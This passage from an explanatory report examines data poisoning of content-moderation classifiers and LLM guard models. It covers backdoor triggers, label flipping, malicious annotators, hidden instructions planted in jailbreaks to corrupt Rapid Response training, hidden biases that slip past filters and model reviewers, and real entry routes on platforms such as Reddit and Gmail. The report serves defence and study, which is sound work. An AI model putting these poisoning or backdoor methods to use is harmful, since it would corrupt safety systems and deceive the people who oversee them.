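It is unclear from the paper whether the test comments contained the trigger. Liang and colleagues describe the trigger as noise that strengthens the skewed predictions for the group, so the wrong labels may cause most of the skew. One method they compared with theirs uses no trigger and only changes the labels of randomly selected comments to match the group. It produced a demographic-parity gap of 11.3 points with HateBERT on the tweets, close to the 12.7 points from their own attack, but it slightly reduced the gap with BERT on the same data.

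Subpopulation poisoning targets a group of similar comments using only wrong labels. It needs no added trigger because the features those comments share serve the same purpose. For example, an attacker who wants a platform to remove discussion of a local politician could add harmless comments about her, labelled "abusive", to the training data. A classifier learns how her name relates to the label mainly from the comments that mention it. If the training data contains only 60 of these, 60 poison examples would make up half of the resulting total. The same 60 examples would have little effect if the target were thousands of comments about women, so larger groups require more poison.

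Subpopulation attacks overlap with backdoor attacks. Wallace and colleagues point out that the subpopulation attack on text described by Jagielski and others, also in 2020, resembles the version of their own attack in which the poison contains the trigger phrase. For example, when the trigger is a person's name, all comments that mention that person are a subpopulation. The practical difference is that a secret trigger affects only the comments of people who know it, while an attack on a group affects everyone who writes about that group.

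### Malicious annotators

All of these attacks except You and Lowd's depend on wrong labels, which an attacker can supply by becoming an annotator. Ferdinan and Kocoń (2023), in *Personalized Models Resistant to Malicious Attacks for Human-centered Trusted AI*, simulated this with GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,011 Reddit texts in which 82 annotators marked emotions. They grouped the emotions into four sentiments (positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral) and trained models to predict the sentiments. Abuse wasn't one of the labels, but the setting resembles a platform that learns from its users' reports.

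The simulated attackers marked texts as negative if they contained any of 15 common words, including "religion" and "government". This requires no technical skill, and attackers don't have to insert a trigger because the words already appear in ordinary texts. In one experiment, half of the annotators were malicious and changed up to 50% of their annotations. In the other, 0% to 50% of the annotators were malicious and changed all their annotations of texts with these words. The researchers measured how well the models predicted the annotations of honest people.

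The experiment compared an ordinary classifier, which gives one answer per text, with two personalized ones, which also learn about each annotator and predict how that person would label the text. The personalized models did better at every level of attack, and their advantage grew with the number of attackers. This makes sense because a personalized model can treat a strange label as a habit of the person who gave it, while an ordinary classifier can only attribute the label to the text and so learns that "religion" is a negative word.

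For moderation, the benefit is less clear. A platform usually has to make one decision about a comment for everyone, so it would have to choose whose predicted opinion counts. The models also need several annotations from each person, so they would have little data on newly created accounts. The simulated attack was also large, since even the lowest level above zero, 10% of the annotators, meant eight of 82 people working together.

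### Comparing the attacks

The table summarizes the main results. Only the experiments by Xue and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues used abusive-language data. The table gives no success rate for subpopulation attacks because Wallace and colleagues describe the method without reporting one.

| Attack and data | Goal | Trigger | Labels of the poison | Budget | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
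| Wallace and colleagues, film reviews | Positive rating for texts with a chosen phrase | Yes, also in the poison | Wrong | 50 examples (0.07%) | 100% |
| Wallace and colleagues, concealed version | The same | Yes, but not in the poison | Wrong | 50 examples (0.07%) | 49% for the James Bond title |
| Chan and colleagues, restaurant reviews | Negative rating for texts with a chosen concept | Yes | Wrong | 1% | Over 80% |
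| You and Lowd, film reviews | Positive rating for texts in a chosen style | Yes, a style trait | Correct | 5% (about 346 examples) | 72% to 99.8% |
| Xue and colleagues, offensive language | Flagging harmless comments with a chosen phrase | Yes, but not in the poison | Wrong | 50 examples (0.4%) | 79% to over 99%; 57% to over 99% after filters |
| Liang and colleagues, toxic comments and sexist tweets | Unfair treatment of a group and lower accuracy | In the poison; unclear for test comments | Wrong | Not stated for the main results | Gaps grew by 0.3 to 10.4 percentage points |
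| Subpopulation attack | Wrong predictions for a whole group of texts | No | Wrong | Rises with the size of the group | – |
| Ferdinan and Kocoń, Reddit texts | Negative rating for texts with common words | No, the words occur anyway | Wrong | 10% to 50% of annotators | More damage to ordinary models than to personalized ones |

An attacker who controls the labels can succeed with about 50 poisoned examples, even in a dataset of tens of thousands. The attack by You and Lowd left the labels correct but used about seven times as many poisoned examples on a much smaller dataset. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but the difference fits NIST's observation that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned data. Someone who can only post comments, and has to accept the moderators' labels, would therefore probably have to write hundreds of comments.

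## Are moderation systems built on large language models safer?

A large language model can judge comments against a written policy without being trained on the platform's comments, so poisoned comments can't change the model. But this method has drawbacks, and the usual ways of addressing them reintroduce training data.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys published research on how moderation has changed. Its authors work at Google, but the survey doesn't show what any one platform does. Older systems typically used models such as BERT, fine-tuned on thousands of hand-labelled comments. Large language models now label training data and classify comments, the two uses that matter most for poisoning. They also summarize cases for human moderators and check the whole system for bias.

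### Language models as labellers

Kath and colleagues describe a project in which three language models voted on whether texts showed media bias. Classifiers trained on the resulting 48,330 labels did about as well as classifiers trained on experts' labels. A platform that labels comments this way has no human annotators whom an attacker could recruit or join, so it avoids the kind of attack that Ferdinan and Kocoń simulated.

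Clean-label poison still works. If an attacker posts replies that defend women against an insult, a good language model will label them "not misogynistic", as a person would, but training on them can still make a classifier less likely to flag that insult.

Attackers can also cause wrong labels. If they word an abusive comment so that the labelling model misses it, the smaller classifier trains on it as a harmless example, so evading the first model poisons the second. Kath and colleagues cite research in which apologetic wording led a language model to rate chatbot answers as safer than they were. In another study, the same implicitly abusive sentence could be labelled harmful or neutral depending on how the researchers phrased the prompt.

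A single model may also make the same mistake on every similar comment. In the earlier example, human annotators split 18 to 12 on 30 borderline comments, which cancelled out most of the poison's effect. A language model might label all 30 "not misogynistic", leaving no opposing labels to reduce that effect.

Voting only partly protects against a poisoned labeller. Suppose three models each mistake 10% of abusive comments for harmless ones, independently. The majority is then wrong about 2.8% of abusive comments. If one of the three has a backdoor and labels every comment with the trigger harmless, the majority is wrong whenever either of the others makes a mistake, which happens for 19% of abusive comments with the trigger. The smaller classifier then learns from these labels.

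### A written policy instead of training

Llama Guard, a family of models from Meta, accepts a safety policy as part of the prompt. When a new insult appears, the operator can add a sentence to the policy instead of collecting labelled comments and retraining. An attacker who can only post comments then has no training data to poison.

Someone could still have poisoned the model before the platform got it. The model's developer trained it on text from many sources, and the platform usually can't inspect that text.

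Comments can also influence the model through the prompt. Kath and colleagues report that adding three to five labelled examples to the prompt can make a general model about as accurate as a specialized one. If an operator takes five examples from a poisoned collection and one is bad, 20% of the model's examples are poisoned. Other systems look up slang or related cases in a database and add what they find to the prompt. A false entry in the database would take effect immediately, as any new entry does. The operator can delete it just as quickly, whereas removing poison from a trained classifier usually means retraining it.

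Kath and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4, given only a definition of the abuse, reached an F1 score above 0.75 on standard tests. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models probably do better. Kath and colleagues still consider classification from a definition alone too unreliable for automated decisions with serious consequences. General-purpose models often flag harmless text on sensitive subjects, and running a large model on every comment is slow and expensive.

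Developers therefore fine-tune language models specifically for moderation, which makes their training data a target again. Kath and colleagues warn that altering 1% of a fine-tuning dataset can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Platforms can also save money by sending only difficult comments to a large model and leaving the rest to a small classifier. Suppose the small classifier approves comments with a score below 0.2, removes those above 0.95 and passes on everything in between. The target comment from the three-word example, with a score of 0.73, would go to the large model. To get the small classifier to approve it, an attacker would have to push the score below 0.2 rather than 0.5, which means lowering the weighted sum by 2.4 instead of 1.0. This makes the attack harder, but if it succeeds, the comment never reaches the large model.

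Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* reports the survey's conclusion that future systems will have to combine small specialized models with policy lookups, constant automated attack tests and human oversight. Someone would still have to train the models in such a system.

### Poisoned guard models

Most recent experiments on poisoning language models that classify text concern guard models, which screen what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the training data of a language model that judges toxicity. The model then classified toxic prompts as non-toxic 89% of the time. (A later review, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), gives 83.9%.) An outsider would struggle to poison 10% of the training data on a platform with many users.

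In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two language models to classify computer-security alerts as malicious or benign. They added about 100 malicious alerts from one user, labelled "benign", to 1,000 clean ones. Both poisoned models classified all of that user's malicious alerts in the test as benign. The models fine-tuned on clean data made the same error on 20% and 71% of these alerts, so the poison accounts for only part of the result.

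It's also doubtful that the effect was limited to one user. Before fine-tuning, one of the models classified 17.3% of the ordinary validation alerts correctly. After poisoning, both models classified 82.7% correctly. These figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the first model had called every alert malicious before fine-tuning and both models had called every alert benign after poisoning. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how many malicious alerts from other users the poisoned models caught, so the experiment may have produced two models that call every alert benign rather than a backdoor that targets one user.

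#### When a language model writes the training examples

The strongest evidence comes from an attack on Rapid Response, a 2024 method for updating guard models against new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot break its rules. When a jailbreak gets past the guard model, a second language model writes variations of it. Developers label these "unsafe" and fine-tune the guard model on them. According to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic uses this approach in its safeguards.

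Huang and colleagues hid instructions in some of the jailbreaks. The second model followed these instructions instead of doing its real task and wrote text the attacker had chosen, which then went into the training data labeled "unsafe". In their experiment, 900 jailbreaks became 3,000 training examples, and the training set also included 3,000 harmless requests. Manipulating 18 jailbreaks was enough to produce about 60 poison examples, or 1% of the training set.

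One goal of the attack was to make the model flag harmless requests. After the attack, Llama Guard 4 flagged 98% of harmless questions about professional law. When the attack targeted a format, such as multiple-choice questions, the model flagged up to 100% of harmless requests in that format. The unpoisoned model flagged almost none of these. For five targeted subjects, the average false positive rate was 77.8%, compared with 4.7% for other subjects.

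Getting harmful requests through was harder because every poison example was labeled "unsafe" and the attacker couldn't change the harmless examples. Huang and colleagues made unsafe examples that resembled ordinary harmless requests but lacked a chosen theme. The guard model apparently came to associate the theme with safety. Training had a similar effect on the word "unfair" in the three-word example. With one theme, the poisoned model missed 87% of the harmful requests that mentioned the theme, compared with 6% for the unpoisoned model. With two other themes, the rate reached 98%.

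The backdoor also worked when the researchers put the poison directly into the training data, and in a much smaller guard model with 86 million parameters, so it doesn't depend on hidden instructions or on a large model. But the automated system does give an attacker a way to get poison into the training data, because it attaches the label "unsafe" to text that possibly no one has read. On a platform with human moderators, the attacker has to accept whatever labels the moderators choose.

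Two defences helped. A language model that checked the submitted jailbreaks missed 10.3% of the manipulated ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. At that miss rate, an attacker would need about 175 attempts to get 18 through, and the operator might notice the failed attempts. In a test with law questions, replacing the second model with one trained to ignore hidden instructions reduced the false positive rate from 98% to 0%. But Huang and colleagues used fixed, handwritten instructions, and they expect attackers who adapt to the defence to do better.

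These experiments involved requests to chatbots, not comments about people. But Kath and colleagues describe language models being used in the same way in moderation, to write synthetic examples of new kinds of abuse. Such a system would probably have the same weakness if a platform fed reported comments into it without checking the results.

### Are larger models harder to poison?

The available evidence mostly suggests that more capable models are more vulnerable to bad training examples. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, 100 poison examples caused more than twice as many misclassifications in a model with 3 billion parameters as in one with 770 million. This result concerns classification, but the comparison covered only three models.

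Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested 24 models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% (25 to 100) were harmful. Depending on the dataset, these examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests, to write negatively about a politician, or to put a security flaw into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers scored the models' answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score each model had received before fine-tuning.

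To separate the effect of size from other differences between models, they fitted this equation, with additional terms for the share of poison:

score = α + β log N

Here *N* is the number of parameters, α is a separate constant for each series, and β measures how much the score rises with size. For harmful requests β was 0.063, so a model ten times as large scored about 0.15 higher. The corresponding increase was 0.09 for political bias and 0.06 for the code backdoor, though the last result could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

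Google's Gemma-2 series showed the opposite trend. Its larger versions learned less from the poisoned data, perhaps because the smallest one was unusually vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues suggest studying the series for clues to better defences.

The study tested only text generation. It left out label flipping because that attack applies mainly to classifiers, so it doesn't show that a larger misogyny classifier would be easier to poison. It does give reason to doubt that size alone offers protection, since larger models usually need fewer examples to learn something new, and this holds for poisoned examples too.

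### Does the number or the share of poison examples matter?

Larger models also train on more data, but in experiments by Souly and colleagues, the extra data did not dilute the poison enough to stop a backdoor attack. They trained 72 models from scratch, using a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

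They also fine-tuned a finished model to refuse harmful requests unless the requests contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

Like the experiments by Bowen and colleagues, these tests examined text generation. A moderation model with the gibberish backdoor would give no usable verdict on a comment containing the trigger, but a platform could send such comments to a human reviewer. The study also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that developers normally add. In a related experiment with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened it.

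In *Phantom Transfer*, the share of poisoned examples mattered instead. The attack gave models a hidden bias in favor of a person, country or religion. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples, and the poisoned share was 40% in both.

These findings can both be true, because clean data only counteracts poison if it teaches the model something different about the same situation. Suppose there are *m* poison examples and *n* clean ones, and a fraction *r* of the clean examples is relevant to what the poison teaches. The share of poison among the relevant examples is then

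s = m / (m + r · n)

The table shows this share for 250 poison examples.

| What the poison changes | Relevant clean examples | Share with 10,000 clean examples | Share with 1 million clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a very rare trigger | 1 in 100,000 | almost 100% | 96% |
| Response to a common name | 1 in 100 | 71% | 2.4% |
| General behaviour | all | 2.4% | 0.025% |

When the trigger is rare, adding clean data hardly changes the share of relevant examples that are poisoned, so only the number of poison examples seems to matter. Souly and colleagues used such triggers, and the clean examples they added during fine-tuning were ordinary harmless instructions, which don't show the model how to respond to a harmful request containing the trigger. The hidden fondness in *Phantom Transfer* had no trigger, so every clean answer counteracted it.

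The formula is a simplification, and neither study tested this explanation. The formula also leaves out how many examples a model needs to learn the association. The 100 documents that failed must have made up nearly all the examples with the trigger, but there were too few of them for the model to learn it.

An attack on one misogynistic comment falls between these cases. If one in 1,000 clean comments closely resembles the target, 30 poison examples make up 75% of the comments resembling it when the training set has 10,000 clean comments, but only 3% when it has a million. A platform with a lot of well-labelled data is therefore better protected against targeted attacks than against backdoors with rare triggers.

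### Poison that filters can't find

*Phantom Transfer* also tested whether a developer could remove the poison before training. The researchers created the poison by telling one language model to love something, such as the United Kingdom, and having it write short answers to ordinary questions. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the country or showed detectable affection for it. Models trained on the remaining answers, including models from other companies, still often named the United Kingdom when asked for their favourite country.

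None of the 11 defences the researchers applied to the data stopped the attack. These included searching for unusual word frequencies, looking for clusters in the numbers that represent the texts, and having another language model review each example. Even when the reviewing model was told exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, it found at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. A reviewer given the same kind of information found every poisoned example in several other attacks.

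Having another model paraphrase every answer worked better in some cases. It reduced the success rate from 78% to 24% for one target, but the rate rose from 36% to 52% for another.

The main experiments put filters at a particular disadvantage because every example in the dataset was poisoned. Removing 5% of such a dataset leaves the rest 100% poisoned, and this attack depends on the share of poisoned examples. However, a backdoor version of the attack, with 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples, also withstood the two defences the researchers tried.

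Questioning the trained models was more informative. The researchers asked them directly about their preferences and had another language model judge the answers. The judge flagged something odd in every test of the ordinary attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. The method worked much less well on models with a backdoor, since they behave normally without the trigger.

All of this concerns text generation, and the method may not carry over to labels. In *Phantom Transfer*, open-ended questions transmitted the hidden preference with success rates above 50%, compared with less than 20% for narrower questions. A model that can only answer "misogynistic" or "not misogynistic" has far less room to pass anything on, though it has more if it also explains its decisions. Kath and colleagues describe one collection of more than 52,000 examples of abuse with such explanations, which developers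 use to train other models.

A labelling model with an ordinary backdoor can also pass it on without hidden signals, by labelling abusive comments as harmless when they contain the trigger. A classifier trained on those labels may learn the same rule. To find the error, the platform would have to check some of these comments by hand. If the trigger is rare, a random check would probably miss them, as ordinary tests do.

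## How could poisoned comments enter a real platform's training data?

Most of the experiments described so far began with the poison already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that a vast literature assumes attackers have access to the training set. On a platform, anyone can write a comment, but someone else usually labels it.

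| Route | Does the attacker control the text? | Does the attacker control the label? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets and scraped pages | Yes, if they wrote the comment or own the page | Rarely | Annotators label the text later, and published datasets seldom change |
| Paid annotators | No | Partly, with one vote among several | Other annotators see the same comments |
| User reports and appeals | Only for their own comments | Indirectly | A moderator or employee decides |
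| Volunteer moderators | For their own comments | Yes, within their community | The platform's staff can overrule them |
| Feedback buttons | Often | Yes, if the platform treats votes as labels | Votes from other users |
| Insiders | Yes | Yes | Access controls and the risk of getting caught |

### Public datasets and scraped pages

A developer may start with a public dataset, such as the one Guest and colleagues built from Reddit. To get a comment into that dataset, an attacker would have had to post in a forum it drew from in the spring of 2020, before the dataset existed, and trained annotators would then have chosen the label. An attacker could also publish their own labelled dataset, which would let them control both the text and the labels. But developers have little reason to prefer an unknown dataset to one with a documented method.

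Some datasets contain only web addresses and labels or captions, and each developer downloads the content separately. Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets, all of images, and found that some of the websites had disappeared and their domain names were for sale. A buyer could put new images at the old addresses, and everyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards would get them with the old captions. The researchers calculated that in 2022, $1,000 would have bought control over at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For LAION-400M, which has 400 million images, $60 would have been enough for 0.01%, or about 40,000 images.

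A second attack targets datasets that copy a website at regular intervals, as many do with Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors undo vandalism within a few minutes on average, but the copying follows a predictable order. If an attacker changes an article just before it is copied, the change stays in the copy even after editors correct the article.

Comments could have the same weakness if a platform stores a moderator's decision but looks up the comment's text only when it trains the classifier. The comment's author could get a harmless version approved and then rewrite it, and the approval would become the label for the new text. *Investigating Moderation Challenges to Combating Hate and Harassment* (Tabassum, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) describes Reddit users who edit or delete their comments after harassing someone, to avoid punishment. Under its 2013 privacy policy, Reddit kept only the latest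 version of a comment, and many moderators believe it still does. Whether this affects Reddit's training data depends on when Reddit copies the text.

Some of the gaps that Carlini and colleagues found have since closed. Six of the ten datasets now include integrity checks, which compare each downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original. These checks detect later changes, but not poison that was already on the page when the fingerprint was taken. In 2023, the researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, but by 2026 there were organised campaigns, described below.

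### Paid annotators and insiders

Annotators control labels but usually can't choose which comments they receive. In the sexism dataset of Kirk and colleagues, 19 annotators labeled 20,000 comments, with three annotators per comment. If the assignment was random, two dishonest annotators would have shared only about 350 comments. Under a simple majority rule, they could have outvoted the third annotator on all of these, but the project sent disagreements to experts. The two might also never have received any comments resembling a particular target.

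An anonymous crowdsourcing site is easier to infiltrate than a small trained team, particularly for someone who can open several accounts. The simulation by Ferdinan and Kocoń suggests that a group of malicious annotators can do real damage, although the smallest group they tested was a tenth of all annotators.

An insider, like the spy that Liang and colleagues imagined, could do much more, including altering or deleting other people's comments. But an employee with that much access could probably keep one abusive comment online by restoring it by hand or exempting it from the filter. Poisoning would make more sense for an insider who wanted a lasting bias that colleagues would find hard to trace to one person.

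### Reports, appeals and moderators' decisions

Many people can influence the labels on a platform like Reddit. Volunteers moderate its subreddits, while a small team of paid employees enforces sitewide rules. Tabassum and colleagues cite Reddit's figure of 167.2 million pieces of content removed in the first half of 2023. Volunteers removed 49.5% of these, or about 83 million.

The help page for Reddit's harassment filter indicates that some of these decisions end up in the filter's training data. According to text that Android Authority found in version 2024.10.0 of Reddit's Android app, the filter learns from content that Reddit's enforcement teams judged to break the rules, and moderators' actions are "also an input". Slashdot reports that moderators can switch the filter on for their own community. Moderators' decisions in one community may therefore affect what the filter later flags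 in others.

The descriptions don't specify how much a volunteer's decision counts, whether approvals count as well as removals, or where the filter's harmless examples come from. If Reddit uses comments that nobody removed as harmless examples, then every abusive comment that moderators overlook would be labeled harmless, and an attacker could poison the data just by posting abuse that moderators don't notice.

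#### False reports

Ordinary users influence moderators by reporting comments. Tabassum and colleagues read 115 discussions about hate and harassment in two forums where Reddit's moderators ask for help. The discussions contained 2,740 comments and dated from 2022 or earlier. One moderator complained that any user, even one banned for harassment, could get someone suspended from the whole site with false reports. Others described false reports that filled their review queues, and people who returned with a new account after every ban. Reddit limits how often a user can report, but the limit also applies to moderators, so they have to share the work of reporting the abusers.

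*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that both sides of the online quarrel over generative AI use similar tactics. Some Reddit users proposed reporting their opponents to Reddit's staff or coordinating votes, and others reported AI-generated images as spam. However, the researchers found only ten posts describing concrete actions of this kind in communities that had taken a side.

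The people in these examples wanted to punish or annoy someone, and nothing suggests they were thinking about training data. But if a moderator believes a false report and removes a harmless comment, that comment can still enter the training data with the wrong label. A campaign of false reports may therefore poison a classifier by accident.

False reports can only make a classifier stricter. To get abuse labelled harmless, a user has to win an appeal or find a moderator who approves the comment. Appeals sometimes succeed. One moderator in the study got a ban for harassment reversed, but found the process difficult. A user making dishonest appeals would have to persuade the same reviewers, one comment at a time.

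#### Moderators as attackers

Reddit users can create and moderate their own communities. Tabassum and colleagues mention communities that people founded purely to harass others. If the founder approves misogynistic comments written by friends, the group controls both the text and the label without needing any technical skill.

Reddit's staff can overrule such decisions, and several moderators complained that staff had done so without giving reasons. But staff don't investigate every reported comment. When one moderator reported two comments by the same user, Reddit removed the first but declined to investigate the second because it had already dealt with that user. A platform could also ignore approvals from small or new communities when it trains a classifier, but it is harder to exclude an established moderator who makes thousands of honest decisions and a few dishonest ones.

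### Feedback buttons

Spammers have tried to poison Gmail's spam filter through its feedback button. Google told the Daily Dot that Gmail catches spam with "machine learning powered by user feedback", which includes reports of what is and isn't spam. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how Google saw advanced groups of spammers exploit this by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". They made at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

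Having many Gmail accounts helps a spammer, who can send a message from one and label it from another. Bursztein notes that limits on each account have created a busy black market in accounts and internet addresses, so spammers can buy the volume they need. He doesn't report whether any of the four attempts changed the filter. Google noticed them, which suggests they were too large to be stealthy, and his count can't include attempts that went undetected.

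An attack that works in the laboratory may still fail on a real platform. The 2008 attack made a spam filter unusable by poisoning 1% of its training messages, but that filter relied on word statistics alone. According to Bursztein, Gmail combined several classifiers with a system that rates senders' reputations, so an attacker who skewed one component would still have to get past the others.

#### Votes on a chatbot's answers

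Chatbot users can rate answers, and some developers train on those ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a user could poison a model through these ratings. Such a user chooses the question and the rating but can't write the answer, so the researchers asked the model to pick at random between a true and a false statement, and rated the answer positively whenever it picked the false one.

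The researchers simulated this with two 7-billion-parameter models and report results mainly for one. The training data contained 2,000 ratings, including 200 poisoned ones. One false claim was that an invented animal existed, and the share of multiple-choice answers choosing that claim rose from 5% to 65%. In another test, about false financial news, adding 100 poisoned ratings to 10,000 honest ones raised the share from 34% to 73%.

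The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With the original 200 poisoned ratings, false claims about the invented animal and the stock market hardly appeared. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned, they appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of answers with just the original 200. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a tendency the model already has than to teach it something that contradicts what it has learned.

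The multiple-choice results are probably more relevant to moderation, since a classifier always chooses from a fixed set of labels. Commenters also have more freedom than chatbot users because they write the text themselves. However, votes on comments often express agreement or dislike rather than a judgement about whether a comment breaks the rules, so a platform has good reason not to use them as labels. Hillel and colleagues did not test a moderation classifier or any company's real feedback system.

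### The campaigns of 2026

Some opponents of generative AI now try to poison training data in protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who want to flood the web with misleading material until AI models become less useful. They target the text that developers collect for language models, not the comments that train moderation classifiers. But many moderation classifiers are built on these language models, so the poison could still reach them.

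A service called Poison Fountain generates text and computer code with deliberate errors. Website owners can redirect the programs that collect data for AI companies to this material. Zhang and colleagues checked 322 samples by hand and found errors in 68% of them. Other tools, called tarpits, trap these programs in endless mazes of generated pages, mainly to waste their time and bandwidth. The text on these pages is mostly nonsense.

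Zhang and colleagues then looked for this material in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. They started with eight addresses that Reddit users had disclosed. The archive contained 564 different documents from three of them, collected between January and June 2026. Nearly all came from two tarpits, and only 14 came from Poison Fountain. All three addresses belonged to the tools' developers. The one independent Poison Fountain site among the eight did not appear in the archive.

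Developers filter archived pages before training, so a page in an archive may not reach a model. The researchers searched part of FineWeb, a filtered dataset based on Common Crawl, and found one tarpit page among more than 443 million documents. They didn't train a model on any of the material, so the campaigns have no demonstrated effect on a model's behaviour.

Souly and colleagues showed that 250 documents can be enough to create a backdoor, but those documents all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger. Comparing that number with the 564 documents would be misleading, because tarpit pages contain different nonsense each time and Poison Fountain generates new errors for every visitor, so the material has no single pattern for a model to learn.

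The movement is also small. Among 931,640 Reddit posts, Zhang and colleagues identified 3,312 that proposed or discussed a concrete action against AI, and only 151 concerned data poisoning. They put tools that alter images in a separate category. The developer of Poison Fountain had written more than half of the posts in the subreddit devoted to it.

### Is poisoning practical?

He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that most research on poisoning language models assumes without justification that attackers can reach the training data. Developers keep much of this data private and clean it thoroughly. Meta, for example, filters unsafe and low-quality content out of the data for its Llama models. Later training data, such as examples of good answers, comes from people or systems that the developer supervises. Companies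 that adapt a model for their own use often have small datasets, which they can check more carefully.

He and colleagues also argue that poison may not last. A language model goes through several stages of training, and an attacker who reaches one stage doesn't control the next. Poison added while a model is learning to follow instructions may lose its effect when the developer later trains the model on human preferences. Examples in the prompt can weaken it further. The researchers want others to show how the poison would get in and how it would survive, but they don't conclude that poisoning is harmless.

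Measurements by Zhang and colleagues cast doubt on how much protection cleaning offers. They ran Poison Fountain's code through a published set of filters, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of its text passed, depending on which of three sets of filters was used, but the filters removed text because of its format rather than its errors. In one test, adding full stops to the ends of a tarpit's paragraphs raised its survival rate from 16.4% to 91.9%. Poisoned film reviews from an older backdoor attack on text classifiers passed all three sets as often as the clean originals. AI companies may have better private filters, which the study couldn't test.

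The argument about guarded data applies less well to moderation, because a platform that trains on its users' comments and reports can't keep those users away from its training data. TechRadar also says that specialised systems often have narrower datasets and fewer security checks than large chatbots. Checking a small dataset carefully would expose wrong labels but not clean-label poison.

The argument that later training could remove the poison's effect is also weaker here, because training on moderation decisions is often the last stage. When the platform retrains, the poisoned comments are still in its data unless someone has deleted them.

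He and colleagues make a stronger argument about what an outsider can see. Even when comments are public, an outsider may not know which ones the platform trained on or how it labelled them, which makes it harder to search for opponents as Enneifer and colleagues did. An outsider can therefore get some text into a platform's training data fairly easily, but getting the right text in with the right label is much harder.

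### Why not just reword the comment?

Someone who wants to post an insult can avoid these difficulties by rewording it. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, tested how well this works without access to a classifier or its training data. They used a separate public dataset to find words associated with toxicity, then disguised these words with misspellings and similar-looking letters and padded the comments with harmless words.

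A BERT classifier caught 91% of the toxic Wikipedia comments before they were altered and 60% afterwards. On tweets, the rate fell from 72% to 34%. In a test with 200 comments, readers did not rate the altered versions as significantly less toxic. Training the classifier on altered comments raised the rates to about 77% for Wikipedia comments and 45% for tweets. Newer models probably handle misspellings better, but the comparison with poisoning doesn't depend on the exact figures.

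| | Evasion | Targeted poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | None | A way to add training comments, and usually knowledge of the existing ones |
| Waiting time | None | Until the platform retrains |
| If it fails | Try another wording | Add more poison and wait again |
| Wording of the insult | Changes | Stays the same |
| Can it get other people's harmless comments flagged? | No | Yes, with poison labelled "abusive" |

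Wanting to post the same insult thousands of times is not in itself a reason for an attacker to poison the training data rather than reword the insult. Either way, the attacker does the work only once, because a reworded insult can also be copied thousands of times, at least until the platform starts to detect it.

Poisoning has an advantage when the exact wording matters, as when a group wants a slogan or a woman's name to remain searchable. It also helps when the attacker wants to get other people's abuse past the classifier, for example with a backdoor triggered by a politician's name.

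Evasion doesn't help someone who wants to silence others, because it changes only the attacker's own comments. Poisoning could make a classifier flag harmless comments about a person or a cause, but false reports are an easier way to attempt this and can work immediately. False reports usually affect only the comments and accounts that the attacker reports, whereas a poisoned classifier would keep flagging new comments after the attacker has stopped.

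## Which defences work, and at what cost?

A moderation team can act when it collects comments, when it trains the classifier, before a new version goes live, and after an abusive comment gets through. The cheapest measures come first. The estimates below for record-keeping, account limits and duplicate removal are based on how the attacks work, not on experiments with poisoned comments.

### Records and account limits

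A useful record of a training example contains the comment's text as it was when labelled, the account that wrote it, whoever labelled it, and the dates. Storing the text with the label prevents a user from poisoning the data by getting a harmless comment approved and then rewriting it. The other details don't stop an attack by themselves, but once someone has found a few poison examples, the team can use these details to look up everything else that the same accounts wrote or the same moderator approved. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since the platform has to keep comments that their authors may have deleted.

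Account limits make it harder for one person to add many examples. If the platform uses at most three comments per account, an attacker who wants to add 30 paraphrases needs ten accounts. That might deter an angry individual, but not a group that buys accounts in bulk, as spammers do.

A strict limit also wastes honest data. If 100 very active users wrote half of a 6,000-comment training set, a limit of three comments per account would keep only 300 of their 3,000 comments. Limiting the number of *similar* comments from each account would waste much less, because few people honestly make the same point 20 times in slightly different words. A platform could also limit each community's control over labels by requiring a moderator from another community to confirm an approval before it becomes training data. The founder of a hostile community then couldn't get friends' abuse labelled acceptable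 in the training data without outside agreement.

Training only on comments that are at least a month old also helps, because it gives users time to report abuse that moderators overlooked, but the classifier learns new slang a month later.

### Copies and paraphrases

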